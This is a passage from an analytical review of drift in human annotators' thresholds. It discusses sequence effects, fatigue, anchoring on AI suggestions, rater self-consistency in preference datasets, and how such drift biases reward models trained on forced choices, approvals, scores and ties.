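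The size of that estimate is uncertain. The batches in the second task contained only ten items, and all ten workers who took a batch saw them in the same order. The expert's yes-or-no labels also don't show how obvious each answer was. If doubtful items happened to follow clear ones in a particular pattern, all the workers would have seen that pattern, and its influence could appear in the model as an effect of the previous answer.

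In the translation dataset, workers used a 100-point slider to score how well a translation preserved the meaning of a reference text. Here the scores moved towards the previous score. The table gives β₁ for each third of a batch of 100 sentences.

| Position in batch | Good workers | Moderate workers | Rejected workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
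| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

The influence of the previous score faded among workers who passed quality checks, but not among those who failed them. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the workers who passed were still learning to use the scale at the start. Fatigue would be expected to make these workers rely more on the previous score as they went on, but there was no sign of this within 100 sentences.

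These coefficients probably understate the effect. The measure of quality was an average of scores from workers who all saw the sentences in the same order, so it included part of the error they shared. Sentences that followed a high-scoring translation received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12. A separate random order for each worker would have let these errors cancel out.

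In another dataset, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. The previous headline had no reliable effect on careful workers' ratings. Six other ratings came between one judgement of, say, anger and the next, which may have been enough to remove any effect. The dataset was also small, with only 100 headlines.

### Why both directions appear

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

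| Labels | Preceding material | Items affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, four grades (the 2013 experiment) | 20 documents on one topic | The next 28 | Contrast |
| Relevance, three grades (Shokouhi and colleagues) | One document for the same query | The next one | Assimilation after Good or Perfect, contrast after Bad |
| Translation scores (Mathur and colleagues) | One news sentence | The next one | Assimilation |
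| Yes/no questions (Mathur and colleagues) | One item | The next one | Contrast or gambler's fallacy |

Length of exposure is the most convincing explanation for the conflicting results of the two relevance experiments. Shokouhi and colleagues argue that a single document hardly changes a judge's idea of how good the documents on a topic are, but may lead the judge to expect another one like it. Twenty good documents can raise the judge's standard. This fits range-frequency theory, in which people judge an item by its place in the whole set. It fits criterion-setting theory less well, because adjustments that fade after a few items should not affect the next 28.

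Topic may also affect how earlier documents influence a judge's label. When every document concerns the same topic, a judge can easily compare the latest one with those before it, and deliberate comparison tends to produce contrast. Pages on different topics, such as tax law and football, offer fewer points of comparison, so the main thing that carries over may be the previous label. But Shokouhi and colleagues found assimilation within a single topic, so a shared topic does not guarantee contrast.

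The answer format may also explain the difference. Someone who assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common may avoid long runs of either, while a slider creates no such expectation. One result that doesn't fit this explanation comes from Ben Carterette and Ian Soboroff, who examined yes-or-no relevance judgements from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search systems. They found that a "relevant" label made another one 22% more likely. However, TREC assessors usually read documents in order of their ID numbers, so similar documents may have been adjacent. None of these studies varied exposure, topic, distance and format separately, so the relative importance of these factors is unknown.

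### Work logs from Bing

In April 2021 a quality score for one part of Bing fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. Staff calculated the score every day from tens of thousands of labels, and it normally varied by about 0.1 points. (Thomas and colleagues describe the score as being on a 100-point scale, but their chart runs from −100 to +100.) Nobody had changed the rating system or the workload, and the team knew of no change to the search engine that could explain the drop. When the team collected new labels, the score returned to normal.

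The unusual labels came mainly from a few countries. In most of these, many people observe a religious festival that began as the score fell. Thomas and colleagues think that hunger, tiredness or a disrupted routine may have affected the judges, but they didn't interview any of the judges. The judges who kept working during the festival may also have been stricter to begin with.

Thomas and colleagues then analysed several hundred thousand labels from routine work. The judges had read tens of pages of guidelines, passed a test and undergone regular audits. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. They rated pages as bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect, and the researchers converted these ratings to scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

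| Influence | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −3.79 to +2.71 points from the average |
| Day of the week | −1.02 to +1.22 points from the average |
| Each additional hour in a session | +1.09 points |
| Each further page from the same website | +0.5 points |
| Individual judge | Baselines from 7 to 79 points |

The lowest scores came between two and six in the morning, and the highest in the morning and early afternoon. The difference of 6.5 points is only about a quarter of the distance between two neighbouring labels. But competing versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so judging one version at night and the other at lunchtime could reverse the result. Weekly patterns varied by country. Judges in the United States gave higher scores at weekends, and those in Spain gave very low ones on Mondays.

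Different people work at different hours, so Thomas and colleagues fitted a model with a separate baseline for each judge, and the hourly differences remained. They could still partly reflect the material, because the system shuffled only the tasks available at the time, so the pages shown at four in the morning may have differed from those shown at noon.

Scores also rose during a session (a run of judgements with no pause longer than an hour), by 1.09 points per hour or 0.013 points per judgement. As a session went on, judges spent less time on each page and their consecutive scores became more alike. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a tired judge finds it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check it thoroughly.

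Mammogram readers and Bing judges both reported fewer problems the longer they worked. The readers became more reluctant to recall women for tests, and the judges became more generous with their scores. A lower threshold for good scores may not fully explain the change at Bing. Scores that grow more alike can also mean that judges are telling pages apart less well, unless so many scores are near the top that they have little room to differ.

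The hourly average hides two opposite trends. Scores rose the longer a judge worked during the day, most steeply around eight in the morning and five in the afternoon, but fell the longer a judge worked at night. If fatigue caused these changes, it does not always make people more lenient.

To look for anchoring, Thomas and colleagues examined the first label of each session in a similar dataset of more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges. Later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect" when a session began with "perfect", and 9% more likely to be "bad" when it began with "bad". The exception was "fair", which became slightly less common after a first "fair".

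Judges who were lenient all day would produce most of this pattern. The stronger evidence is that the rate of agreement with the first label fell with each label from the second to about the tenth, then levelled off. A constant difference between judges cannot cause such a decline.

A randomly drifting threshold could also explain the pattern in the Bing data, because it makes neighbouring labels alike. The data therefore support some movement that lasts for about ten items, but they do not show that the first label caused it. They also show assimilation across mixed topics, which is consistent with the idea that contrast is more likely when a judge compares many documents on one topic.

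Raters appeared to score websites higher as they became familiar with them. Each further page from the same site scored about half a point more, so the fifth scored about two points more than the first. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things one has seen before. Sites that appear often may also be better, which could explain part of the increase. If the effect is real, raters might come to favour the recognisable style of a chatbot they see every day, though the study did not involve chatbots.

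In side-by-side comparisons, judges favoured the page of results on the left. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained judges two versions of a page that differed only in colour, one with the usual white background and one with a glaring green background that made the text hard to read. The green version won 32% of the time when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. This difference corresponds to shifting the decision threshold about 0.17 standard deviations away from zero on the scale of perceived differences between the two pages.

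Experienced judges showed a much smaller preference for the left. In more than 50,000 comparisons, being on the left increased a page's share of preferences by about 2%. This is evidence that forced choices involve a threshold, and it indicates roughly how large that threshold is among trained judges. Thomas and colleagues do not report whether the preference changed over a session, so the figure is evidence of bias but not of drift.

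The preceding item in one project's log may not be the last thing the judge rated, so anyone looking for sequence effects in such logs also has to know what else the judges were doing. On Microsoft's labelling platform as a whole, more than half of the judges worked on at least two kinds of task within a typical 12-minute window.

### Drift beside differences between raters

The largest differences in the Bing analysis were between judges. Their baselines ranged from 7 to 79 points, and the middle half spanned 13 points. At an increase of 1.09 points per hour, a judge would have to work for 12 hours without a long break to move 13 points.

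Drift can still matter more than these differences when many people share it. If the judges' baselines follow a bell curve, a middle half spanning 13 points implies a standard deviation of about 10, so the average of 100 randomly chosen judges would vary by only about one point. Adding judges does not reduce a shift they all share, such as one that affects everyone at four in the morning or a whole country during a festival.

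Large individual differences also appear in labels for harmful language. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets with a model that gives every annotator a separate baseline. In the two datasets they examined in full, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no personal characteristic such as age or gender had a clear effect on its own. Earlier work on the offensiveness data had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues think the individual baselines may explain why those effects disappeared.

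Some annotator characteristics did interact with the text. In the offensiveness dataset, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. A single baseline per annotator cannot represent that difference, because it shifts all of an annotator's ratings by the same amount. The baseline also stays fixed from the first item to the last, so a model that relies on it would treat drift as unexplained variation.

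### Long-term stability and self-agreement

In 2017 Kenji Hata and colleagues analysed millions of image annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that people who repeated the same tasks for weeks or months kept nearly the same quality. Their later quality could be predicted from their first few tasks. This is good evidence against a general decline over time, but weaker evidence about thresholds, which can move without much effect on accuracy.

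A more direct check is to have a person judge the same item twice. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, found that TREC had done this by accident. Its collections contain near-identical documents, such as copies of a website or repeated news stories, and assessors had often judged both copies for the same topic. Between 15% and 24% of these pairs received conflicting labels, depending on the collection and the number of relevance grades.

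Those percentages cover only pairs in which the assessor marked at least one copy relevant, so the rate for all duplicates would be lower. Such a rate can also occur without drift. An assessor with a fixed threshold who marks each copy relevant with a probability of 90% would label the two copies differently in about 18% of the counted pairs.

In the largest collection, copies with conflicting labels were on average 213 documents apart, while copies with matching labels were 131 apart. Conflicting copies were further apart in all five groups of collections, and the difference was statistically significant in three. A slowly drifting threshold would cause more conflicts between distant copies, whereas independent errors would cause conflicts equally often at every distance.

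Memory could produce the same pattern, because an assessor who recognises a recent document can repeat the earlier label without judging it again. Scholer and colleagues found that decisions on similar documents influenced later ones, which makes this explanation more plausible. The design therefore cannot show how much of the additional disagreement comes from drift rather than forgetting.

Most of the conflicts involved borderline documents. In the two collections with three grades, 72% and 82% of conflicts were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant", and only about 7% were between the lowest and highest grades. Small shifts in a threshold would affect borderline documents, but so would random variation around a fixed threshold.

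Conflict rates also varied widely by topic. About a quarter of the topics that Scholer and colleagues could test had more conflicts than chance would explain, with rates between 36% and 79%. Assessors may not have had a clear idea of what counted as relevant for some topics. A project that measures self-agreement only on its clearest question would miss this problem.

Few annotation projects measure whether raters' thresholds drift. Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed research on language technology in 2023 and found that it rarely reports whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels. Most papers do report agreement between annotators, but that can miss drift the annotators share.

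### Suggestions from AI systems

To save time, many projects have a model propose a label and ask a person to confirm or correct it. The suggestion can anchor the person's judgment. Thomas and colleagues describe experiments by Carsten Eickhoff in which judges first labelled a document from made-up descriptions and did not adjust their rating after seeing its real content. In another condition, judges followed fake ratings that they believed came from other people. Eickhoff designed the interfaces to provoke such effects, so the experiments show that the effects can occur but don't measure how often they do.

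Suggestions can also improve labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to classify tweets about government measures against the pandemic. One group worked without suggestions. The other two received them from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets, and for one of these groups the model later also trained on each student's own labels.

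On 60 control tweets, students without suggestions agreed with the experts 71% of the time, compared with 91% for those who had suggestions from the unchanging model and 83% for those who had them from the updated model. Agreement among the students also rose. Updating the model did not help, but it did not cause a visible decline. That group's accuracy was 84% in the first round and 82% in the second.

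However, the model's suggestions were unusually accurate on the control tweets. These came from the 200 tweets used to develop the model, and its suggestions matched the experts' labels on at least 94% of them. On tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. The students' high scores therefore show that they usually accepted good suggestions, but not how they handled wrong ones, which must have been far more common among the new tweets.

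When annotators see a model's suggestions, agreement between them is a poor measure of accuracy, because people who accept the same mistaken suggestion agree with one another. Their errors will also resemble the model's instead of cancelling out. Earlier studies of expert annotators found no measurable bias from suggestions, but students and crowd workers may be less able to recognise a mistake.

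Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what makes people overlook mistakes. (Jacob Beck also led the work on question order.) They showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. Workers marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors, and they measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

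Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect. They missed more of the wrong figures than the others did but also rejected fewer of the right ones, which shows that the small extra effort had raised their threshold for saying "incorrect". Accuracy barely changed, at 68% with the extra typing and 66% without it. A project that asks for a written reason only when a rater rejects an answer may create the same incentive.

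Attitudes towards AI also predicted how people used the suggestions. Some of the workers had answered a questionnaire a week before the task. Sceptics caught more errors than those who liked AI and automation, but also rejected more correct figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but that advantage depends on how often the suggestions are wrong, which was more than half the time in this test. With a system that is nearly always right, being quick to reject suggestions could make a person less accurate.

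A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. The type of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's definitions. These workers were checking facts, and they would have much less to check in an AI's suggested score for helpfulness.

Jacob Beck and colleagues also tested whether early experience has a lasting effect. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. The two groups performed practically the same on the remaining seven tables. An earlier experiment they cite, however, found that people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

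Several features of the design limit what the null result means for annotation work. Workers appear to have received no accuracy feedback, so someone who overlooked the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less. Everyone also saw suggestions, so the experiment measures changes in how people treat them, not the strength of the anchor compared with having none. Finally, ten tables give workers little time to form an opinion of the AI, while an annotator who works with the same system for months has much more.

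## Repeated human judgements of model outputs

If a person judges the same response twice and gives it different labels, the change cannot be due to the response's quality. Repeated judgements are therefore a direct way to look for threshold drift in preference data. Several recent studies of model outputs include them and find that people often contradict themselves. But inconsistency alone does not show that a threshold has moved, because people with fixed thresholds also contradict themselves on borderline cases.

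### Similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for contradictions. They argue that many ratings do not express a real preference, because people answer questions even when they have no opinion or form one on the spot.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom then conversed with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own messages and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores.

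In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of requests to an AI assistant, not of model outputs, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person rated all 150 requests in a different random order, with a fixed example for each end of the scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar two texts are, on a scale where 1 means identical. They looked for pairs that the same person had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

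Many of these differences are not contradictions. The 673 cases in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected one request to receive a higher harm rating. One request, for example, asked how a school records grades, while its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the person rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as expected. In only 31 cases did the scores differ that much in the wrong direction, and in about 82 they differed that much on equivalent requests. (The remaining cases presumably differed by exactly 15 points.)

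The 82 cases make up 29% of the ratings of equivalent requests. Ordinary noise could produce that share. If a rater's threshold never moved but each score varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 29% of pairs would differ by 15 points or more. But only 3% would differ by more than 30 points, and in the data 17% did. Some people must have misread a request, lost concentration or reacted strongly to the wording.

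Wording mattered for two requests about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which received average scores of 80 and 65. Each person saw the requests in a random order, so a threshold that drifted during the session would have affected both equally on average and cannot explain the gap.

In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical messages, but only 65 had identical responses. In the rest, people were scoring different responses, so the different scores don't by themselves show that the raters were inconsistent.

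A robustness check by Ghafouri and colleagues has the same problem on a larger scale. With the same similarity cut-off, they count 43,933 pairs in PRISM, 55% of them inconsistent. Even at a similarity of 1.00, they count 26,582 pairs, although only about 500 of the dataset's 27,172 messages repeat an earlier one, so most of these pairs are probably different responses to a single message. They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure is close to the 55% from the robustness check and may have the same flaw.

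### The 44 identical cases

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the two scores were for the same response from the same model to the same message. They differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

These cases cannot show how often people change their minds, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points. The 44 cases could come from 60 identical pairs or from 600. The selection also inflates the average difference, since it leaves out every pair with similar scores.

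Ghafouri and colleagues read the cases and attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. All 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and the like fell into the first group. That result follows largely from the method, since the researchers considered whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such an exchange. They acknowledge that the sorting required interpretation and that others might classify borderline cases differently.

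Some of the 44 may not be repeated judgements. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model together. A model can easily write the same reply twice to a message such as "Thank you", so a participant may have scored two identical texts at once. The three scores for the greeting must come from at least two turns, so at least one person rated the same reply on separate occasions. Researchers could check the rest because the released data include an identifier for each turn.

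Even true repeats would not be enough on their own to show drift. If a person's threshold has moved, their other scores from around the same time should have shifted in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues measured the size of the differences between scores, not whether later scores tended to be higher or lower.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently, without repeated judgements. They sorted the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores.

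A rater with good judgement can have a high ratio, because a theme may contain both mild and serious requests, and separating them well produces widely spread scores. Raters with a ratio above the median gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. They may have been more erratic, but strict raters can also look consistent because many of their scores are crowded near 100.

The 18.6% also seems to combine two results. In the simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues drew five raters at random for each request and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the cutoff. Of the 150 verdicts, 17 (11%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two numbers add up to 28, or nearly 19% of the requests.

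Any new selection of raters would change some verdicts, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. A fair baseline would be the number of verdicts that change after half the raters are removed at random.

Removing raters can also change the average threshold without correcting any drift. Suppose half of the raters flag a request once its harm reaches 40, the other half flag it once its harm reaches 60, and nobody's threshold ever moves. Dropping the second group lowers the average threshold from 50 to 40. A filter that compares raters with one another would also leave any shared drift in the data.

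A filter can also discard good labels, because removing a rater whose threshold moved only in the last hour discards all their earlier work too. Correcting the labels instead would require estimating each rater's threshold at the time of each label. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether their filtering would improve a reward model remains an open question.

### Retests of preferences and similarity ratings

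In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information they had supplied. They could rate either response much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68.0%).

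In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, first overall and then, a day later, separately for meaning and form. In each round, every rater saw three pairs a second time, in reverse order and after at least 12 other items.

| Judgement | Interval | Repeats | Same answer |
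|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, first called "slightly better" | Three days | 29 | 17 (59%) |
| Preferred response, first called "much better" | Three days | 46 | 34 (74%) |
| Overall similarity | At least 12 items | 24 | 16 (67%) |
| Similarity of form | At least 12 items | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| Similarity of meaning | At least 12 items | 24 | 19 (79%) |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the first two rows count how often the person preferred the same response, whatever the strength of the preference, while the other three count identical scores.

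A fixed threshold could easily produce the 68.0%. If a person has an 80% chance of choosing response A each time they see a certain pair, they will choose A twice 64% of the time and B twice 4% of the time, so their two choices will match 68% of the time without any drift. Strong preferences seem more stable than slight ones, as expected under this explanation, but with so few comparisons the difference of 15 percentage points could be due to chance.

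The 68.0% reflects only which response a person preferred, so it would not show whether raters had become harder to please or had moved the boundary between "slightly better" and "much better". Slight preferences were less consistent, so the researchers built and tested their reward model only on the clear ones, which made up 291 of the 673 comparisons in which someone had preferred one response. A rater who became more reluctant to say "much better" would therefore have contributed fewer comparisons to the model.

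Every repeated similarity rating was within one point of the original, but both rounds together took only about an hour, so some raters may have remembered their earlier answers. Qiu and colleagues report the average size of the changes but not their direction. The average size would be the same if eight raters all moved up one point or if four moved up one point and four moved down one point, but only the first pattern would suggest a shared shift.

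Raters agreed with themselves much more than with one another. When scoring similarity of meaning, they repeated their exact score 79% of the time, but agreement between raters was only 0.33 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Raters seem to have had different ideas of what makes two texts similar in meaning, but each rater's idea was fairly stable over this short period.

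### Disagreement over ties

Raters often disagree about whether a difference is worth reporting, even when they would not choose opposite winners. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) asked six people to compare 120 pairs of answers and excluded one rater who agreed less with the others. The remaining five declared a tie 23% of the time. In 63% of the disagreements between two of these raters, one had declared a tie and the other had chosen a winner.

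The 63% is not far above chance. If people answered at random and called ties 23% of the time, about 54% of their disagreements would be between a tie and a choice of winner. Stronger evidence that ties matter is that agreement was fairly high when both people chose a winner (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement).

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares systems that propose research ideas. Two human judges gave the same verdict in 44% of comparisons and chose opposite winners in 10%. In the remaining 46%, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner.

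These results could arise because raters have different tie thresholds, or because raters share one threshold but judge with some noise, so that a pair near the boundary looks slightly different to one person and equal to another. Neither result comes from one person judging the same pair twice, so neither shows that anyone's threshold moved. They still show that many comparisons lie near the boundary between a tie and a choice, where a small shift in the threshold would change the label.

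### Criteria revised during grading

People can also change what they are looking for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied developers who graded language model outputs and set criteria for judging them. These criteria are requirements such as accuracy or brevity, not the threshold c of signal detection theory. The developers revised their criteria quickly, and reading the outputs helped them do so. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

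Criteria drift and threshold drift can produce the same change in labels. Suppose a rater approves a long answer in the morning and rejects an equally long one in the afternoon. The rater may have started to count brevity as a requirement, which is criteria drift, or may have cared about brevity all along and become stricter about it, which is threshold drift in the strict sense. Asking raters for their reasons would help to tell the two apart.

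Some changes in labels are improvements. A rater may approve several confident answers before discovering that one cites a book that does not exist, then start checking references and reject more answers. Someone who looks only at the approval rate might mistake this for fatigue or impatience and try to restore the rater's original standard, which would make the data worse.

The older labels then need review because they still reflect the weaker standard. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers updating a marking scheme when they notice a common mistake, and suggest reassessing earlier outputs after the criteria change. They also warn that any change to the model or its instructions can change the criteria, so people may have to grade again whenever the outputs change.

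However, new criteria are not always better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes experts and lay users who wrote criteria before and while reading outputs. They paid less attention to some of their earlier concerns once they had seen the outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their focus. For example, people may stop thinking about safety if none of the outputs contains a dangerous error, even though safety still matters for outputs they have not seen. The paper therefore raises the question of how much of the change is real criteria drift and how much is a reaction to a particular set of outputs.

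*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found drift and disagreement among people who evaluated language model answers over three rounds. They also tended to merge separate criteria into a few general impressions. But the third round used a more analytical procedure than the earlier ones, so some of the change may have come from the task.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that people's standards shifted between two waves of rating research ideas. The researchers had adjusted a system for generating ideas to match the ratings from the first wave. Higher ratings in the second wave could therefore mean that the system had improved or that people had become more generous, so the researchers compared the waves after correcting for drift. The study is closer to the problem facing preference data than most laboratory work is, though research ideas are harder to judge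 than many everyday chatbot answers.

### Timing and order in the released data

Testing an existing dataset for drift requires knowing who gave each label and in what order. Kirk and colleagues note that earlier preference datasets often gave little information about the raters, such as an identifier for each person. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same people rated similar items. They say more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, alternative wordings or timing information that such tests require.

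PRISM contains much of the data needed to study drift. It gives every rater a pseudonymous identifier, numbers the turns in each conversation, and records when each conversation ended and how long it lasted, so researchers can put most of a person's ratings in order. However, the identifiers of responses within a turn are in random order, so researchers cannot tell where each response appeared on the screen or test whether raters came to favour one position as they worked.

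A simple trend in PRISM scores would still be hard to interpret. Participants continued each conversation with the model they had rated highest at the start, so scores could rise in later turns just because the models they liked least were no longer included. Comparing only the first turn of each conversation would avoid this problem, but participants also chose their own topics and may have asked harder or easier questions over time. Some completed the task in several sessions, and the recorded duration of a conversation can include a long break.

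PluriHarms offers a cleaner comparison because all 100 raters scored the same 150 requests, each in a different random order. If the researchers recorded those orders, they could compare each person's first 50 scores with their last 50. That would give 5,000 scores in each group, and the random order would make the requests in the two groups about equally harmful on average. A consistent difference of a few points would then be good evidence that the raters drifted in the same direction, at least over a session of about an hour.

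## How threshold drift would bias a reward model

People often contradict themselves when they judge the same response twice, and a drifting threshold may cause some of these contradictions. Whether the drift harms a reward model depends largely on the format of the labels. The same drift can have no effect on one kind of preference data and reverse the ranking of two models in another. The worked examples below use invented figures, and the most similar experiments altered labels artificially.

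### Forced choices

Suppose responses A and B make impressions of strength qA and qB on a rater whose threshold is c. The rater finds A better than the threshold by qA − c, and B by qB − c. In a forced choice, only the difference between these two amounts matters:

(qA − c) − (qB − c) = qA − qB

When a rater chooses between two responses, the threshold cancels as long as it is the same for both. Training on these choices can't reintroduce it, because the Bradley–Terry loss also depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

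A preference for one side of the screen does not cancel, because it favours only one of the responses. But if the software places the responses at random, the preference favours each equally often. If the true reward gap is 0.5 and a rater adds 0.5 to whichever response is on the left, the better response wins 61.6% of the time, averaged over both positions, which corresponds to a gap of 0.47. Even a strong preference for one side therefore reduces the measured gap only slightly as long as the positions are random.

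### Approve/reject labels and separate scores

With approve/reject labels, the rater compares each response with a threshold, so a change in the threshold can change the label. Suppose version 2 of a model is better than version 1 by 0.3 standard deviations of the raters' impressions. Raters judge version 1 first, with a threshold at which they approve half of its responses. By the time they judge version 2, their threshold has risen by 0.4 standard deviations.

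| Arrangement | Version 1 approved | Version 2 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stays fixed | 50% | 62% |
| Version 2 judged after the rise | 50% | 46% |
| Half of each version judged before the rise, half after | 42% | 54% |

In the second row, the better version appears worse. The third row has just as much drift, but raters apply the lenient and the strict threshold equally often to both versions, so the gap between them is almost as wide as it would be without drift.

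A rise of 0.4 is large, but novices in the blood-cell experiment shifted by about 0.6 when they had feedback. A smaller rise can still hide much of an improvement. If the threshold rose by 0.19, the shift estimated for mammogram readers over the course of 200 women's mammograms, raters would approve 54% of version 2's responses. The apparent gain would be four percentage points instead of twelve.

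Separate scores fail in the same way if developers later turn them into pairs. If a rater scores A while the threshold is at c₁ and B when it has moved to c₂, the difference between the scores is

(qA − c₁) − (qB − c₂) = (qA − qB) + (c₂ − c₁)

The second bracket does not depend on either response. If A comes from version 1 and B from version 2, B should get the higher score in 58% of randomly matched pairs. When the threshold is 0.4 higher for version 2, B gets the higher score in only 47%. Nothing in the format of the resulting dataset shows that raters judged the two responses by different standards.

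When a rater scores both responses in one sitting, the threshold shift cancels out again, though rounding can interfere slightly. Suppose a rater's impressions of two answers are 4.6 and 4.0 on a five-point scale, which round to scores of 5 and 4. If the rater becomes stricter by 0.3, the impressions become 4.3 and 3.7, which both round to 4, so the preference becomes a tie even though both impressions shifted equally.

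### Ties

When raters can declare a tie, their choices also depend on the tie threshold α. If A's reward exceeds B's by Δ, raters prefer A with probability σ(Δ − α) and B with probability σ(−Δ − α). The table shows what happens to a pair with Δ = 0.5 when a rater becomes more reluctant to pick a winner.

| | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 57% | 43% |
| B preferred | 33% | 21% |
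| Tie | 9% | 36% |
| Apparent gap if developers drop ties | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Apparent gap if ties count half for each side | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Dropping ties widens the apparent gap because a rater who is more reluctant to choose makes proportionally fewer choices for B than for A. The apparent gap is the logarithm of the ratio of A choices to B choices, and it grows with α but never exceeds 2Δ. A drifting tie threshold therefore distorts how strongly the data favour A, but the data still favour A. Raising the threshold also shrinks the dataset, from 91 of every 100 comparisons at the lower threshold to 64 at the higher one.

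If raters have to choose even when they see no difference, the error is in the opposite direction. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that the estimated gap is then too small, assuming that people pick at random between responses they would have called tied. The last row of the table follows from the paper's formula. So developers who know that a tie threshold has risen also need to know how ties were handled to tell the direction of the error.

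Graded comparisons create the same problem. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta used only the top two for training, so the boundary between "slightly better" and "better" worked like a tie threshold. Raters who became more sparing with "better" would have supplied fewer training pairs, and the remaining pairs would have looked more one-sided.

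Meta's earlier *Llama 2* (2023) report shows how hard it is to recognise such a change. Over successive weekly batches, raters placed more of their comparisons in the lowest category, "negligibly better or unsure". The report attributes this to better models, whose responses are harder to tell apart. That is plausible, but a rising tie threshold would produce the same trend.

The prompts can also change the tie rate. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were ties. In a sample of 3,000, ties were 37% more likely than usual for the easiest queries and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' overall ratings had almost no effect on the likelihood of a tie.

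In contrast, Lee (2026) finds in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that ties on the same website are concentrated among pairs of models that users prefer about equally often. On either account, a project whose tie rate rises should check whether its prompts or models have changed before it blames the raters.

### When raters change what they value

A tired rater who skims may rely more on length or tone. This raises the scores of some responses and lowers others, whereas a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount.

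Suppose a rater's impression is a weighted sum of accuracy and length, and that A is more accurate than B by one unit while B is longer by one unit. The perceived difference is

Δ = w_accuracy × 1 − w_length × 1

With weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for length, Δ is 0.7 and the rater prefers A 67% of the time. If fatigue changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.8, Δ becomes −0.2 and the rater prefers A 45% of the time. Forcing a choice does not prevent this shift, because the weights that determine Δ have changed. These weights are invented, and the fatigue experiments described earlier did not test whether tired readers of long texts rely more on length.

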